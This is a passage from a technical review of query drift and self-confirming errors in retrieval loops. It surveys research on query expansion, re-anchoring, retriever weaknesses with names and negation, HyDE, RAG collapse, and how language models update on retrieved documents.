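| ROBUST2004 | +13.5% | +13.9% | 124 | 98 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GOV2 | +6.5% | +9.8% | 171 | 116 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

On WT10G, standard expansion raised MAP by 5.2% even though it hurt slightly more queries than it helped. On GOV2, a collection of government web pages, expansion removed a total of 171 relevant documents from the top 20 for some queries and added about as many for others, so the overall share of relevant documents in the top 20 did not change.

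REXP takes the word weights p that the standard method suggests and chooses final weights x that minimise

−p·x + (κ/2)·xᵀΣx.

The left-hand term rewards words that look useful. The right-hand term penalises uncertain choices, using a matrix Σ of relations between words, and κ sets how heavily risk counts. Further constraints keep the weight of the original query's words high and prevent the new words from all relating to one part of the query. If expansion looks too risky, REXP barely changes the query.

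Collins-Thompson also varied the mixture from the original query alone to the expansion words alone. On five of the six test sets, standard expansion with little or no weight on the original query put fewer relevant documents in the top 20 than no expansion did. But keeping the original words did not fully solve the problem. In REXP, the constraint that protects those words strongly affected MAP but had little effect on R-Loss. The relations between words in Σ did more to reduce the risk.

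### Several rounds of feedback

Most of this work expands a query once. Kurland, Lee and Domshlak, in *Better than the Real Thing?* (2005), built a system much closer to a retrieval loop. Its main document-based version works as follows:

1. The system searches with the original query, q*, and weights the top documents by how well they match it.
2. It uses each of those documents as a query and finds the documents that match it best.
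3. It gives each document credit for every query document it matches, with more credit for a close match and for a query document with a high weight.
4. The scores become the weights for the next round, and the system repeats steps 2 and 3, for up to five rounds in total.

After the first search, the retrieved documents completely replace the user's query. Kurland and colleagues hoped that these documents would contain useful words missing from the user's two-to-five-word query. They also warned that a few irrelevant documents in an early round could seriously skew later rounds, and they proposed several ways to "re-anchor" the process. The field's use of "re-anchor" comes from this work.

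Two precautions apply to every version. The system runs only a few rounds, and it can take more documents from the first search than from later ones, because that search is closest to what the user asked. The other methods change the scores:

- **Interpolation** gives document d the final score λ·S(d) + (1 − λ)·p_d(q*). S(d) is its score from the feedback rounds, and p_d(q*) measures how well it matches the original query. The system first puts both on the same scale.
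- **Re-ranking** keeps the 1,000 documents with the highest S(d) and sorts them by p_d(q*) alone.
- **Truncation** discards all but the top 1,000 documents after each round and leaves their scores as they are.

The system can apply interpolation and re-ranking once at the end or after every round. The table gives average precision and recall, as percentages, for three news collections, one of which also contains government documents. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top 1,000 results.

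| Method | AP89 | AP88+89 | LA+FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query only | 20.7 / 48.7 | 24.3 / 66.6 | 21.7 / 48.8 |
| Feedback without re-scoring | 22.8 / 51.4 | 28.5 / 70.0 | 21.6 / 53.2 |
| Re-ranking at the end | 22.8 / 57.3 | 28.3 / 71.1 | 22.5 / 59.7 |
| Re-ranking every round | 22.8 / 58.0 | 28.0 / 68.1 | 22.5 / 59.5 |
| Interpolation at the end | 24.5 / 59.8 | 30.3 / 75.6 | 23.0 / 56.0 |
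| Interpolation every round | 24.3 / 59.1 | 30.3 / 75.6 | 23.0 / 56.0 |
| Truncation every round | 19.7 / 51.1 | 26.9 / 63.4 | 16.8 / 31.6 |

Interpolation gave the highest average precision on all three collections, and applying it every round was no better than applying it once. Truncation lowered average precision on every collection compared with leaving the scores alone. It is the only one of these re-scoring methods that never uses the match with the original query, so the drifting scores decide which documents stay in the shortened list.

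The best number of rounds was low without protection against drift and higher with it, so re-anchoring made longer loops usable. Their benefit is less clear. The relevance model, a standard one-round feedback method that RM3 builds on, scored 24.7%, 32.7% and 22.0% in average precision, beating interpolation on two of the three collections. Kurland and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best average precision, so these are best-case figures for every method. Repeated feedback also seems to bring small returns with real user judgements. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of relevance feedback strategies* describes one round as often very useful and two as sometimes marginally more useful.

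### Does convergence mean correctness?

A retrieval loop may stop finding anything new before it has found the right material. Singh and Croft (2016) studied this kind of convergence in *Iterative Search using Query Aspects*. Their system takes up to 50 words from the top ten documents and adds each word separately to the original query. It runs the resulting queries, collects more words from their results, and continues until no new words appear.

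This process converged for all 250 queries Singh and Croft tried, on a collection of 528,155 news articles. It stopped at the second level of searching with 50 words per query, and at the third with 25. The system then added the best ten of the collected words to the original query, which kept a weight of 0.8. MAP was 0.277, compared with 0.250 for RM3 and 0.256 when the words came from a single round. Singh and Croft tuned the settings, apparently on the same queries, so the gain on new queries might be smaller.

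The gain shows that the process can find useful words, but another result from the same study suggests that convergence doesn't identify the correct ones. Two rules for selecting words both converged on every query, but on different sets. The sets averaged 188 words under one rule and 148 under the other, and neither set contained the other.

Singh and Croft attribute the convergence to different queries repeatedly producing the same words. A drifted search can also converge. In the copper mines example, the version of Rocchio that returns to q₀ converges after one round, with Chile still the heaviest word in the query.

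### Merging results and filtering the feedback documents

Another precaution is to merge the expanded query's results with the original query's, without changing the expanded query itself. Zighelnic and Kurland (2008) tested this in *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion*. The merged results were significantly better than the original query's and more robust than the expanded query's.

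Zhang and colleagues independently tested two of these merging formulas. CombMNZ adds a document's scores from the two lists and doubles the total if the document appears in both. Interpolation takes a weighted average of the scores. On ROBUST2004, the share of queries that did worse than with no expansion fell from 44% to 19% with CombMNZ and to 29% with interpolation. Mean average precision (MAP) was 32.6% with CombMNZ and 34.5% with interpolation, compared with 32.8% for expansion alone.

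CombMNZ reduced MAP from 39.7% to 35.4% on one of the other news collections. This is probably because it gives higher scores to documents that the original query also found, while much of the benefit of expansion comes from documents that the original query missed. Interpolation kept MAP at 39.5% on that collection and still reduced the share of harmed queries from 28% to 16%, although Zhang and colleagues had picked the best weight for each collection.

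Web search engines face the same risk when they rewrite queries using records of what users clicked. Sheldon, Shokouhi and colleagues (2011) found that these rewrites were sometimes very good but prone to topic drift, and trained a system to merge results from the rewrites with those from the original query.

Like Mitra and colleagues, Otero and Parapar tried to choose better feedback documents, but they used a language model to do it. The model judges whether each of the top documents is relevant to the original query, and RM3 then takes expansion words only from the documents judged relevant. Every new word therefore comes from a real document, which avoids the invented terms that can appear in other recent methods, where a language model writes the expansion itself.

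The two models tested as filters were Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, and MonoT5, a model trained specifically to judge relevance. The settings were tuned on separate queries. The table shows average precision.

| Method | ROBUST04 | WT10G |
|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0.183 | 0.152 |
| RM3, no filter | 0.200 | 0.159 |
| RM3, Llama filter | 0.214 | 0.172 |
| RM3, MonoT5 filter | 0.232 | 0.204 |
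| RM3, Llama filter with detailed relevance instructions | 0.239 | 0.212 |
| RM3, perfect filter | 0.275 | 0.283 |

The detailed instructions were the test collections' own descriptions of what counts as relevant. Adding them produced the larger gain for Llama, and Otero and Parapar report a sharp drop in the number of queries that expansion harmed. But users rarely write such descriptions, so the result with the short query alone is closer to ordinary use. The results from the perfect filter, which used the human judgements, show that much of the possible gain has yet to be achieved.

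A relevance filter would not fix the copper mines query. Both Chilean documents are relevant, so even a perfect filter would keep them, and "Chile" would still be added to the query. The filter can remove documents about the wrong subject, but it does not check whether the rest cover the subject evenly.

### What carries over to language models

An added word affects retrieval in the same way whether it came from a search result, like "Chile" in the copper mines query, or from a model's mistaken belief, like "Josef Hale" in the lighthouse example. Remedies that use the original query should therefore also limit how far a mistaken partial output can move a search. RM3 reserves a share of the query's weight for the user's words, but search agents that write their own queries have no equivalent.

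The 44% rate of harm on ROBUST2004 is weak evidence of how often a language model's own queries mislead it, because these engines expand short queries by formula and no model reads the results. An expansion system also forms no answer of its own. Even when its query drifts towards Chile, it can never meet the third condition for self-confirming drift, which concerns what the model does with its error. It also cannot detect that its results look wrong and start again, as a language model sometimes does.

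Average precision could also miss the problem altogether. An assessor who judges pages only by topic would mark every page about the lighthouse's designer as relevant, including those that name the wrong person. The mistaken query's three results, which all supported Josef Hale, would then get a perfect score.

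## Which documents a mistaken query brings back

In the lighthouse example, a retriever that counted shared words returned three documents naming the wrong designer, Josef Hale. Real retrievers use better scores, but most still measure how closely a document resembles the query, not whether the query is true. The amount of false support this produces depends on the kind of mistake, the retriever and the collection.

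### Wrong names

In a lexical retriever, a wrong name can affect a document's score more than the rest of the query does. BM25 weights each query word by roughly the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose a collection has one million documents, of which 100,000 contain "designed" and 1,000 contain "Hale". The weight is about 2.3 for "designed" and 6.9 for "Hale", so matching "Hale" adds three times as much to a document's score.

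Dense retrievers compare meanings, but they also favour exact matches of names. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, turned facts from Wikipedia articles into questions such as "When was Seyhun born?" and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect, using 250 questions for each test. A document that called the man "Seyhun", as the question did, tended to score higher than the same document with "Houshang Seyhoun". The retrievers also gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, gave the answer in the opening sentence or repeated the name. Most scored a document somewhat higher if it contained the answer, but this effect was often weaker than the others.

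Fayyaz and colleagues then combined these features in pairs of documents. One document in each pair repeated the name from the question and said something irrelevant about it. The other contained the answer, placed between eight sentences from an unrelated article. The best of eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 8.0% of pairs, and the worst in 0.4%. Few real documents are arranged this badly, so these figures describe a worst case. The questions also contained no errors, but the results suggest that a dense retriever searching with "Josef Hale designed the Carrow Point lighthouse" would give a high score to a short text that names Hale early and often, much as a lexical retriever would.

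### Telling support from denial

Some mistakes get the names right but reverse the fact, such as a claim that a drug works when trials found that it does not. Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023), in *NevIR*, tested whether retrievers can tell a statement from its reversal. They collected 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that differ in a negation or a similar reversal. In one paragraph of a pair, steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada"; in the other, it did so throughout both countries. For each paragraph, a crowd worker wrote a query that only that paragraph answers.

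A retriever gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both queries. Guessing therefore scores ½ × ½ = 25%, and a retriever that always ranks the same paragraph first for both queries scores zero. None of the dense retrievers that represent a text as a single vector reached 12%, so they mostly ignored the difference. Three people who each tried ten pairs made no mistakes. A simple word-matching method scored 2%, but it was at a disadvantage because queries could not include words that appeared in only one of the two paragraphs.

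In *Reproducing NevIR*, Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test and added newer models. Some of these were rerankers, which re-sort a short list of results from the first search. A reranker can process the query and a document together, which is more accurate but too slow for a whole collection.

| Model | Type | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | Dense retriever | 6.5% |
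| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Dense retriever | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Dense retriever | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-base | Reranker | 34.9% |
| Jina reranker v2 | Reranker | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Language model as reranker | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Language model as reranker | 77.3% |

Training on negation raised one dense retriever's negation score from 11.1% to 50.1% but made its ordinary search results very poor. Another version, chosen to balance negation and ordinary search, scored 48.9% on the former and more than three times as high as the first version on the latter.

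More recent dense retrievers still have this weakness. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, had a language model rewrite documents to support the opposite of an original claim. For example, it changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated". They then searched with neutral topics and compared the scores of each original and its rewrite, for up to 63,372 pairs per retriever. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 83.9% of pairs. A Qwen3 retriever did so in 58.1% and a Jina one in 56.3%, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

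BM25 probably separates the two versions because the rewriting removed words that the original shared with the topic, not because it handles negation better. Neither version is the correct result for a neutral topic. The important finding for a retrieval loop is that the dense retrievers gave a claim and its reversal almost the same score. If they do this for mistaken queries too, a query that gets a fact backwards should not push documents that contradict it out of the results. The mix of supporting and contradicting documents would then depend mainly on the contents of the collection. A wrong name is a more serious problem, because documents about the right person may not resemble the query closely enough to rank highly.

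### When a false claim retrieves its own refutation

The same closeness means that a query containing a false claim can retrieve a correction. According to *MOLDCAST* (2026), a paper on searching for contradictions, a claim, its paraphrase and its contradiction all lie close together in a dense retriever's vector space. A query that gives the wrong population for a town in 2010 is therefore close to a passage with the right figure, but also to every passage that repeats the wrong one.

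Ordinary similarity cannot separate the two groups. Suppose a score treated closeness as a sign of contradiction. A claim and its paraphrase both contradict the correct passage, so both would have to be close to it. They would then be close to each other as well, and the score would wrongly count them as contradicting each other. *MOLDCAST* instead uses a squared difference between values for the two texts. With one value a for the query and one value b for the passage,

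(a − b)² = (a², −2a, 1) · (1, b, b²).

Two texts that agree can have the same value while both differ from a third. The right-hand side is a dot product, so a system can store one vector per passage and search them in the usual way. However, scores on existing tests of contradiction search may be misleading. *MOLDCAST* reports that the generated contradictions in these tests can often be recognized by their style, so a method can score well without comparing them with the query.

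There must also be a document that corrects the error, either by denying it explicitly, as in "It was Ada Venn, not Josef Hale", or by stating the right fact about a subject that the query identifies correctly. The page with Jesse Hogan's true height did the latter. A widespread misconception is likely to have explicit refutations because people have noticed it and written about it. An error the model invented probably has none, though there may be little written support for it either.

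Even when corrections exist, there may be few of them, and a loop that reads only its top three or five results could easily miss them. According to *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), contradictory evidence is statistically rare and worded differently from supporting evidence, so the system it describes for biomedical questions searches for contradictions separately. The system retrieves 1,000 documents with BM25, keeps sentences that match one of 23 patterns such as "no evidence of", and uses a trained model to pick out the contradictions. These patterns would still miss a plain statement that Ada Venn designed the lighthouse, since it contains no negation.

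Fact-checking benchmarks give a rough idea of how often searching with a claim retrieves the evidence about it, because systems use both true and false claims as queries. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung et al., 2025) reports that BM25's top five results contained 31.0% of the required evidence on FEVER, which uses Wikipedia, and 51.2% on SciFact, which has only 5,183 scientific abstracts. Contriever, a dense retriever, found 26.8% and 55.1%. These averages combine true and false claims, so the rate for false claims alone could differ.

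### Queries written from the model's memory

Some systems deliberately search with text that may be false. HyDE, which uses a dense retriever, works as follows:

1. A language model writes one or more passages that answer the question, without searching.
2. The retriever's encoder g converts the question q and the passages d₁ to d_N into vectors.
3. The system averages them: v = (g(q) + g(d₁) + … + g(d_N)) / (N + 1).
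4. The retriever returns the real documents whose vectors are closest to v.

Query2doc was designed for the same purpose but can use BM25. The model writes one passage, and the system searches with several copies of the question followed by that passage. Yoon and colleagues used five copies.

Both methods assume that an invented passage resembles a real answer more than the question does. In Query2doc, the copies of the question reduce the effect of wrong facts in the passage. Suppose the passage in the lighthouse example is "Josef Hale designed the Carrow Point lighthouse", and the retriever counts each word as often as it occurs in the query. "Designed", "Carrow", "Point" and "lighthouse" now count six times each, and "Josef" and "Hale" once. Document 3, which names Hale, scores 26. Documents 1 and 2, which name Venn, score 24, and Hale's other two documents score 20. The top three contain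 two documents for Venn and one for Hale, as with the neutral query. But if the passage used Hale's full name four times and the other words still once, Hale's documents would fill the top three.

Yoon and colleagues asked whether these methods work because the model already knows the answer. They split each generated passage into sentences and removed any that only repeated the claim. They called a claim "matched" if GPT-4o-mini judged that the benchmark's own evidence implied at least one of the remaining sentences. Across seven models, three benchmarks and both methods, between 27.6% and 83.5% of claims were matched.

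The table shows the percentage of required evidence in the top five results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages.

| Benchmark and method | Claim alone, all claims | With passage, all claims | With passage, matched | With passage, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
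| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |

Both methods helped on average, but on unmatched claims they did worse than the average for searching with the claim alone. Yoon and colleagues suggest knowledge leakage, meaning that the models had seen much of the evidence in training. Benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how well the methods would work on new or obscure subjects.

The table does not prove that the passages harmed the unmatched searches. The claim-alone column covers all claims, and the unmatched ones may be harder. "Unmatched" also includes passages that are irrelevant to the evidence as well as those that contradict it. The study therefore does not show how much a false passage harms a search, which is the main issue for self-confirming drift. It does give a reason to doubt that a model's memory makes good queries when the model does not know the answer, which is when retrieval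 matters most.

### How much weight the generated text gets

A poor result from HyDE could come from bad text or from a bad way of combining it with the query. Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs*, tested the two separately. They compared text from the collection with text a Qwen model generated from memory, using up to eight documents or passages in each case. They also varied the formula for adding the text to the query. The table gives the average nDCG@20 over 13 retrieval tasks. This score is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first 20 results.

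| Source of added text | BM25, Rocchio | Contriever, simple average | Contriever, Rocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Top results, unfiltered | 37.3 | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| Top results that the model judged most relevant | 43.0 | 35.5 | 35.6 |
| Passages from memory (HyDE) | 44.5 | 32.7 | 37.1 |
| Both relevant results and passages from memory | 45.2 | 38.0 | 39.5 |

With Contriever, the real text of the relevant results does better than HyDE's invented text under the simple average, but worse under Rocchio's formula. The simple average treats the question as one of nine vectors, giving it 11% of the weight, while the Rocchio version gives it 40%. Part of HyDE's weakness under the simple average therefore seems to come from giving the question too little weight, which fits the earlier evidence for re-anchoring.

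HyDE scores higher than real documents because it always supplies eight passages, while the model may judge only a few search results relevant. When Jedidi and Lin limited HyDE to the same number of texts, the scores were equal with Contriever (35.6) and close with BM25 (43.8 against 43.0). With BM25, real documents overtook HyDE once the model had more than about 40 results to choose from.

A two-step method raised the BM25 score from 44.5 with HyDE alone to 46.1. The system searched with HyDE's passages, selected relevant documents from the results, and then used those documents to expand the original question. Expanding the question with documents instead of the passages removes invented wording from the final query. But if the invented passage had named Josef Hale, the first search might find Hale's documents, and a relevance filter would keep them.

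Another result hints that generated text narrows what the next search finds. Jedidi and Lin gave the model retrieved documents to read before it wrote its passages. HyDE's search results scored higher than those of a fine-tuned version of Contriever, 44.5 against 40.4, but giving the model HyDE's documents led to a lower final score, 46.1 against 47.3. The suggested explanation is that HyDE favours real documents that look like its own passages, so its results are more repetitive. The study did not measure this directly. Its tasks also include SciFact, so knowledge leakage may have raised some of the scores for text the model wrote from memory.

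### Many reformulations at once

A system can rewrite a query several ways and combine the results. This can find more relevant documents, but each added rewrite could drift from the original question. In *When More Reformulations Hurt*, Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand (2026) tested this with GenQR, which uses a language model to rephrase the question. Recall in the top 100 results fell as the number of rephrasings grew from 3 to 50, and at 50 it was lower than with the original question alone.

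Their remedy, ReformIR, learns which rephrasings to trust for each question:

1. The system searches with the original question and each of the m rephrasings, using BM25, and puts all the results in one pool.
2. It gives each document d a list of scores, x_d, which holds its BM25 score for every rephrasing and for the original question. A final score uses RM3 to measure how much its vocabulary resembles that of documents already judged relevant.
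3. It predicts the document's relevance as s(d) = w · x_d, where w contains one weight for each score. The weights start at random values.
4. It sends the documents with the highest predictions to a reranker, MonoT5, which judges them against the original question only.
5. It adjusts w to reduce the squared difference between the predictions and the reranker's scores, then returns to step 3 until it has used up its budget of 50 or 100 documents.

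In a simplified example that ignores the other scores, rephrasing A asks who the lighthouse's architect was, and rephrasing B asks when the architect retired. One document scores 2 for A and 0 for B, and the reranker gives it 1. Another scores 0 for A and 2 for B, and the reranker gives it 0. The weights that fit these results are 0.5 for A and 0 for B. From then on, a strong match with B doesn't move a document up the queue.

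ReformIR's recall stayed high and stable as the number of rephrasings grew. Venktesh V and colleagues ran this test on DL19, the same test set they had used to tune their settings. They also reported recall with five rephrasings on three other sets. All the systems in the table used the same reranker.

| Test set | Original question | GenQR | GenQR with ReformIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL19 | 48.8% | 51.0% | 56.1% |
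| DL20 | 58.4% | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| DL21 | 33.1% | 31.8% | 40.3% |
| DL22 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 23.6% |

On DL21, even five rephrasings did slightly worse than the original question until ReformIR reweighted them. Some of ReformIR's gain may come from the RM3 score, since adding RM3 to the original question raised recall to 37.5% without any rephrasings.

ReformIR protects better against off-topic drift than against false support. Its reranker scores documents against only the original question, so it doesn't penalize a document about Ada Venn for failing to mention Hale. But like any relevance filter, it would also accept a document that names Hale. MonoT5-base, the version used here, got only 34.9% of the NevIR pairs right.

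### When the output changes the collection

In a longer loop, a model's answers become documents that later searches return, and the query can stay the same throughout. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, starting from real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times from its sources, then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which Druck and Smith call self-authored. These articles became possible sources for the next round.

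They used three designs:

- **Replace All** replaced every source with a self-authored article in each round, for 10 rounds.
- **Replace One** replaced one original source per round, for 20 rounds.
- **Search** kept the original pages and added self-authored articles to the collection one at a time, for up to 30 rounds. A retriever chose the ten best-matching pieces of text in each round.

For questions that compare named things, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", answers counted as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same ones. For broader questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, they counted as collapsed if GPT-5.2 judged all ten sampled pairs of answers, out of 45 possible pairs, to be paraphrases.

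By this definition, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. The reported rates imply that about 126 had already met it in the first round, before the model had seen any of its own articles. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat, which was tested with all three designs on the same questions.

| Design | Comparison questions, start | Comparison questions, end | Broader questions, start | Broader questions, end |
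|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3.0% | 88.1% | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | 3.0% | 88.1% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | 2.0% | 77.2% | 31.6% | 75.4% |

The answers did not collapse when no sources were self-authored. A single self-authored article had a large effect. In the second round of Replace One, answers to 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7% when every source was self-authored. The Search design is the most realistic, but it added no new pages by other writers, who would normally keep publishing.

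Collapse means that answers become uniform, whether or not they are true. Druck and Smith left out factual questions, for which identical answers can be correct. Still, the loop can make a chance result look like agreement. One streamer appeared in half of the first answers to the Twitch question and in every answer five rounds later, while another, who had appeared often, vanished. Nine separate runs ended with different lists.

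This is not self-confirming drift as defined earlier, because the query does not depend on an error. Detecting the problem would require a copy of the collection from before the model's articles were added. Comparing the results with those of a neutral query would not reveal it, because both searches would use the altered collection.

Retrieval and citation could both favour the model's own text in this loop, but the evidence is stronger for citation. In the second round of Replace One, the model cited 38.9% of its own articles, 9.4% of original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated and 7.4% of those it classified as human-written. Part of the gap reflected quality as GPT-5.2 judged it, but among sources with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the model still cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the originals. The model may have favoured the style of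 its own articles or agreed with their content, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The retriever in the Search design also returned self-authored text more often than expected from its share of the collection. Every self-authored article was an expanded answer to the exact question, so a close match was likely whoever had written it, and the result does not show that retrievers favour machine-written text in general. Larger pieces of text led to faster collapse, which fits the idea that complete, direct answers have an advantage. In June 2026, the detector classified 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions as AI-generated. Druck and Smith also report that AI now writes about as many online articles as people do, so that figure does not show a preference either. A fair test would compare human and machine texts with the same content.

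Outsiders can also change a collection on purpose, by planting documents that redirect later searches.

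## How the model updates on documents its own query selected

If the model makes a mistake before a search, that mistake is usually still in the prompt when the model reads the results, next to documents it helped select. The model may then repeat its own text, and it may also treat a one-sided set of documents as if a neutral search had found them.

### Does a model abandon an error that is already in its context?

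In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong drafts affect a model's next attempt. The models did no searching, so the results cover only the effect of reading an earlier mistake. The team tested 11 models on eight sets of problems, including competition mathematics, science questions, code and number puzzles. Each model attempted the problems from scratch, then again with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. Its instructions were to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution.

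The drafts came from the three best open-weight models on each task, so a model sometimes read its own mistake and sometimes another model's. The researchers used only problems on which those three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 competition problems and 132 graduate-level science questions. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 and Gemini on the science questions because of the cost.

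| Model | Maths, no draft | Maths, one wrong draft | Maths, two | Science, no draft | Science, one wrong draft | Science, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 |

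On the four maths sets, most open-weight models lost between 10 and 20 points, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six. The strongest models of late 2026 may lose less. But retrieval systems commonly use small and open-weight models, for which the effect is large.

Models also copied the structure of the wrong drafts. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, and each solution can be drawn as a tree. Cheng and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch. This remained true when the prompt no longer included an invitation to reuse sound ideas.

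Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not reliably help. On one maths set, GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.2% with no draft, 43.8% with an unlabelled draft, and 25.0% with a prompt that repeatedly labelled the draft "INCORRECT". On general-knowledge questions, however, five of six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with none, perhaps because the label ruled out one of the four options. The science questions are also multiple choice but showed no such gain.

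Cheng and colleagues also looked separately at runs in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. In these runs, Nemotron-32B scored higher than it did from scratch on one maths set (93.3% against 83.8%), but GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 57.2% to 33.9% on another, so some models can follow a draft even after judging it incorrect.

GPT-OSS-20B then received its own previous answer as the draft in each round, and its accuracy gradually declined. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts when the final answer was instead the most common one from independent attempts. Voting works because separate attempts don't pass errors to each other. If each attempt is right 60% of the time and all the wrong attempts agree, the majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. Five rounds of refinement lack this protection because one early mistake can affect every later round.

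Removing all drafts would also remove correct ones, which usually help. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. On one maths set, its score with one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had reached with no draft. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

### Snowballing and the separate-session test

An earlier study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), showed that a model can justify a wrong answer with claims it identifies as false when asked about them separately. The study used 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with yes or no more than 95% of the time, then justified that answer. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a new session, it answered no when asked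 whether 13 is a factor of 9677.

ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false justifications in a new session, and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so gaps in knowledge don't fully explain those errors. This is also why some systems verify claims without showing the model its draft.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. They answered all the senator questions correctly, and the error rate fell to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, it had made a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked separately. Current models usually reason before they answer, so committing to an answer in the first word is less of a problem now. The results of Cheng and colleagues, whose models did reason first, suggest that earlier text still influences what models write next.

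Later work also separates noticing an error from fixing it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers told five models whether their first answer to a four-option question was wrong. This raised accuracy above that of ordinary self-review, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. The models varied widely in how often they found the right answer after being told they were wrong. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would succeed a third of the time.

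### When documents support both sides

In a retrieval loop, the model has both its own draft and the retrieved documents. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how models weigh documents that conflict with what they remember. The researchers first asked a model a question with no documents and recorded its answer and explanation. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent passage supporting a different answer. Finally, the model answered again with various mixtures of documents that supported or contradicted its first answer.

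The table shows how often the model kept its original answer, as a percentage of the cases in which it chose one of the two answers. The questions were about facts from Wikidata.

| Documents for the original answer | Documents against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
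| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 |

When all the documents contradicted its answer, GPT-4 nearly always changed it. It kept its answer half the time when one document supported it and two contradicted it. A query that contains a mistake may therefore do harm by bringing in just one document that agrees with the mistake, even if other documents contradict it.

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Part of it could be reasonable, since a reader with good reason to trust their memory should keep their answer when the documents are evenly split. But ChatGPT favored its memory more often with two documents on each side (63.3%) than with one (43.0%), which is harder to justify because adding equally strong evidence to both sides should change nothing. However, some of the added documents came from Wikipedia, so the two sides may not have been equally convincing.

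The order of the documents also mattered, so the retriever's ranking can affect the answer in another way. Llama 2 7B kept its original answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting document came first and 82.8% of the time when the contrary document came first. Order made almost no difference for GPT-4. All of these models are several generations old, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

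### Treating selected documents as neutral evidence

A model that isn't biased toward its draft can still reach the wrong conclusion if it ignores how its query selected the documents. Let X be the claim that Josef Hale designed the Carrow Point lighthouse. The table gives made-up probabilities that a retrieved document states X.

| Query | If X is true | If X is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
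| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Names Hale | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 |

By Bayes' rule, each document that asserts X multiplies the odds on X by the ratio for the query that found it. Suppose the odds start even and a query that names Hale returns four documents, all asserting X. A reader who assumes the neutral rates reaches odds of 3⁴ = 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%. The correct odds are 1.125⁴, about 1.6 to 1, or 62%. This support is weak evidence because a query that names Hale nearly always finds support for him. The reader would need 38 such documents to justify odds of 81 to 1.

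Multiplying the ratios assumes that the documents are independent given whether X is true, but real documents often copy each other. If all four repeated a single source, they would count as one document, and the correct odds would be only 1.125 to 1.

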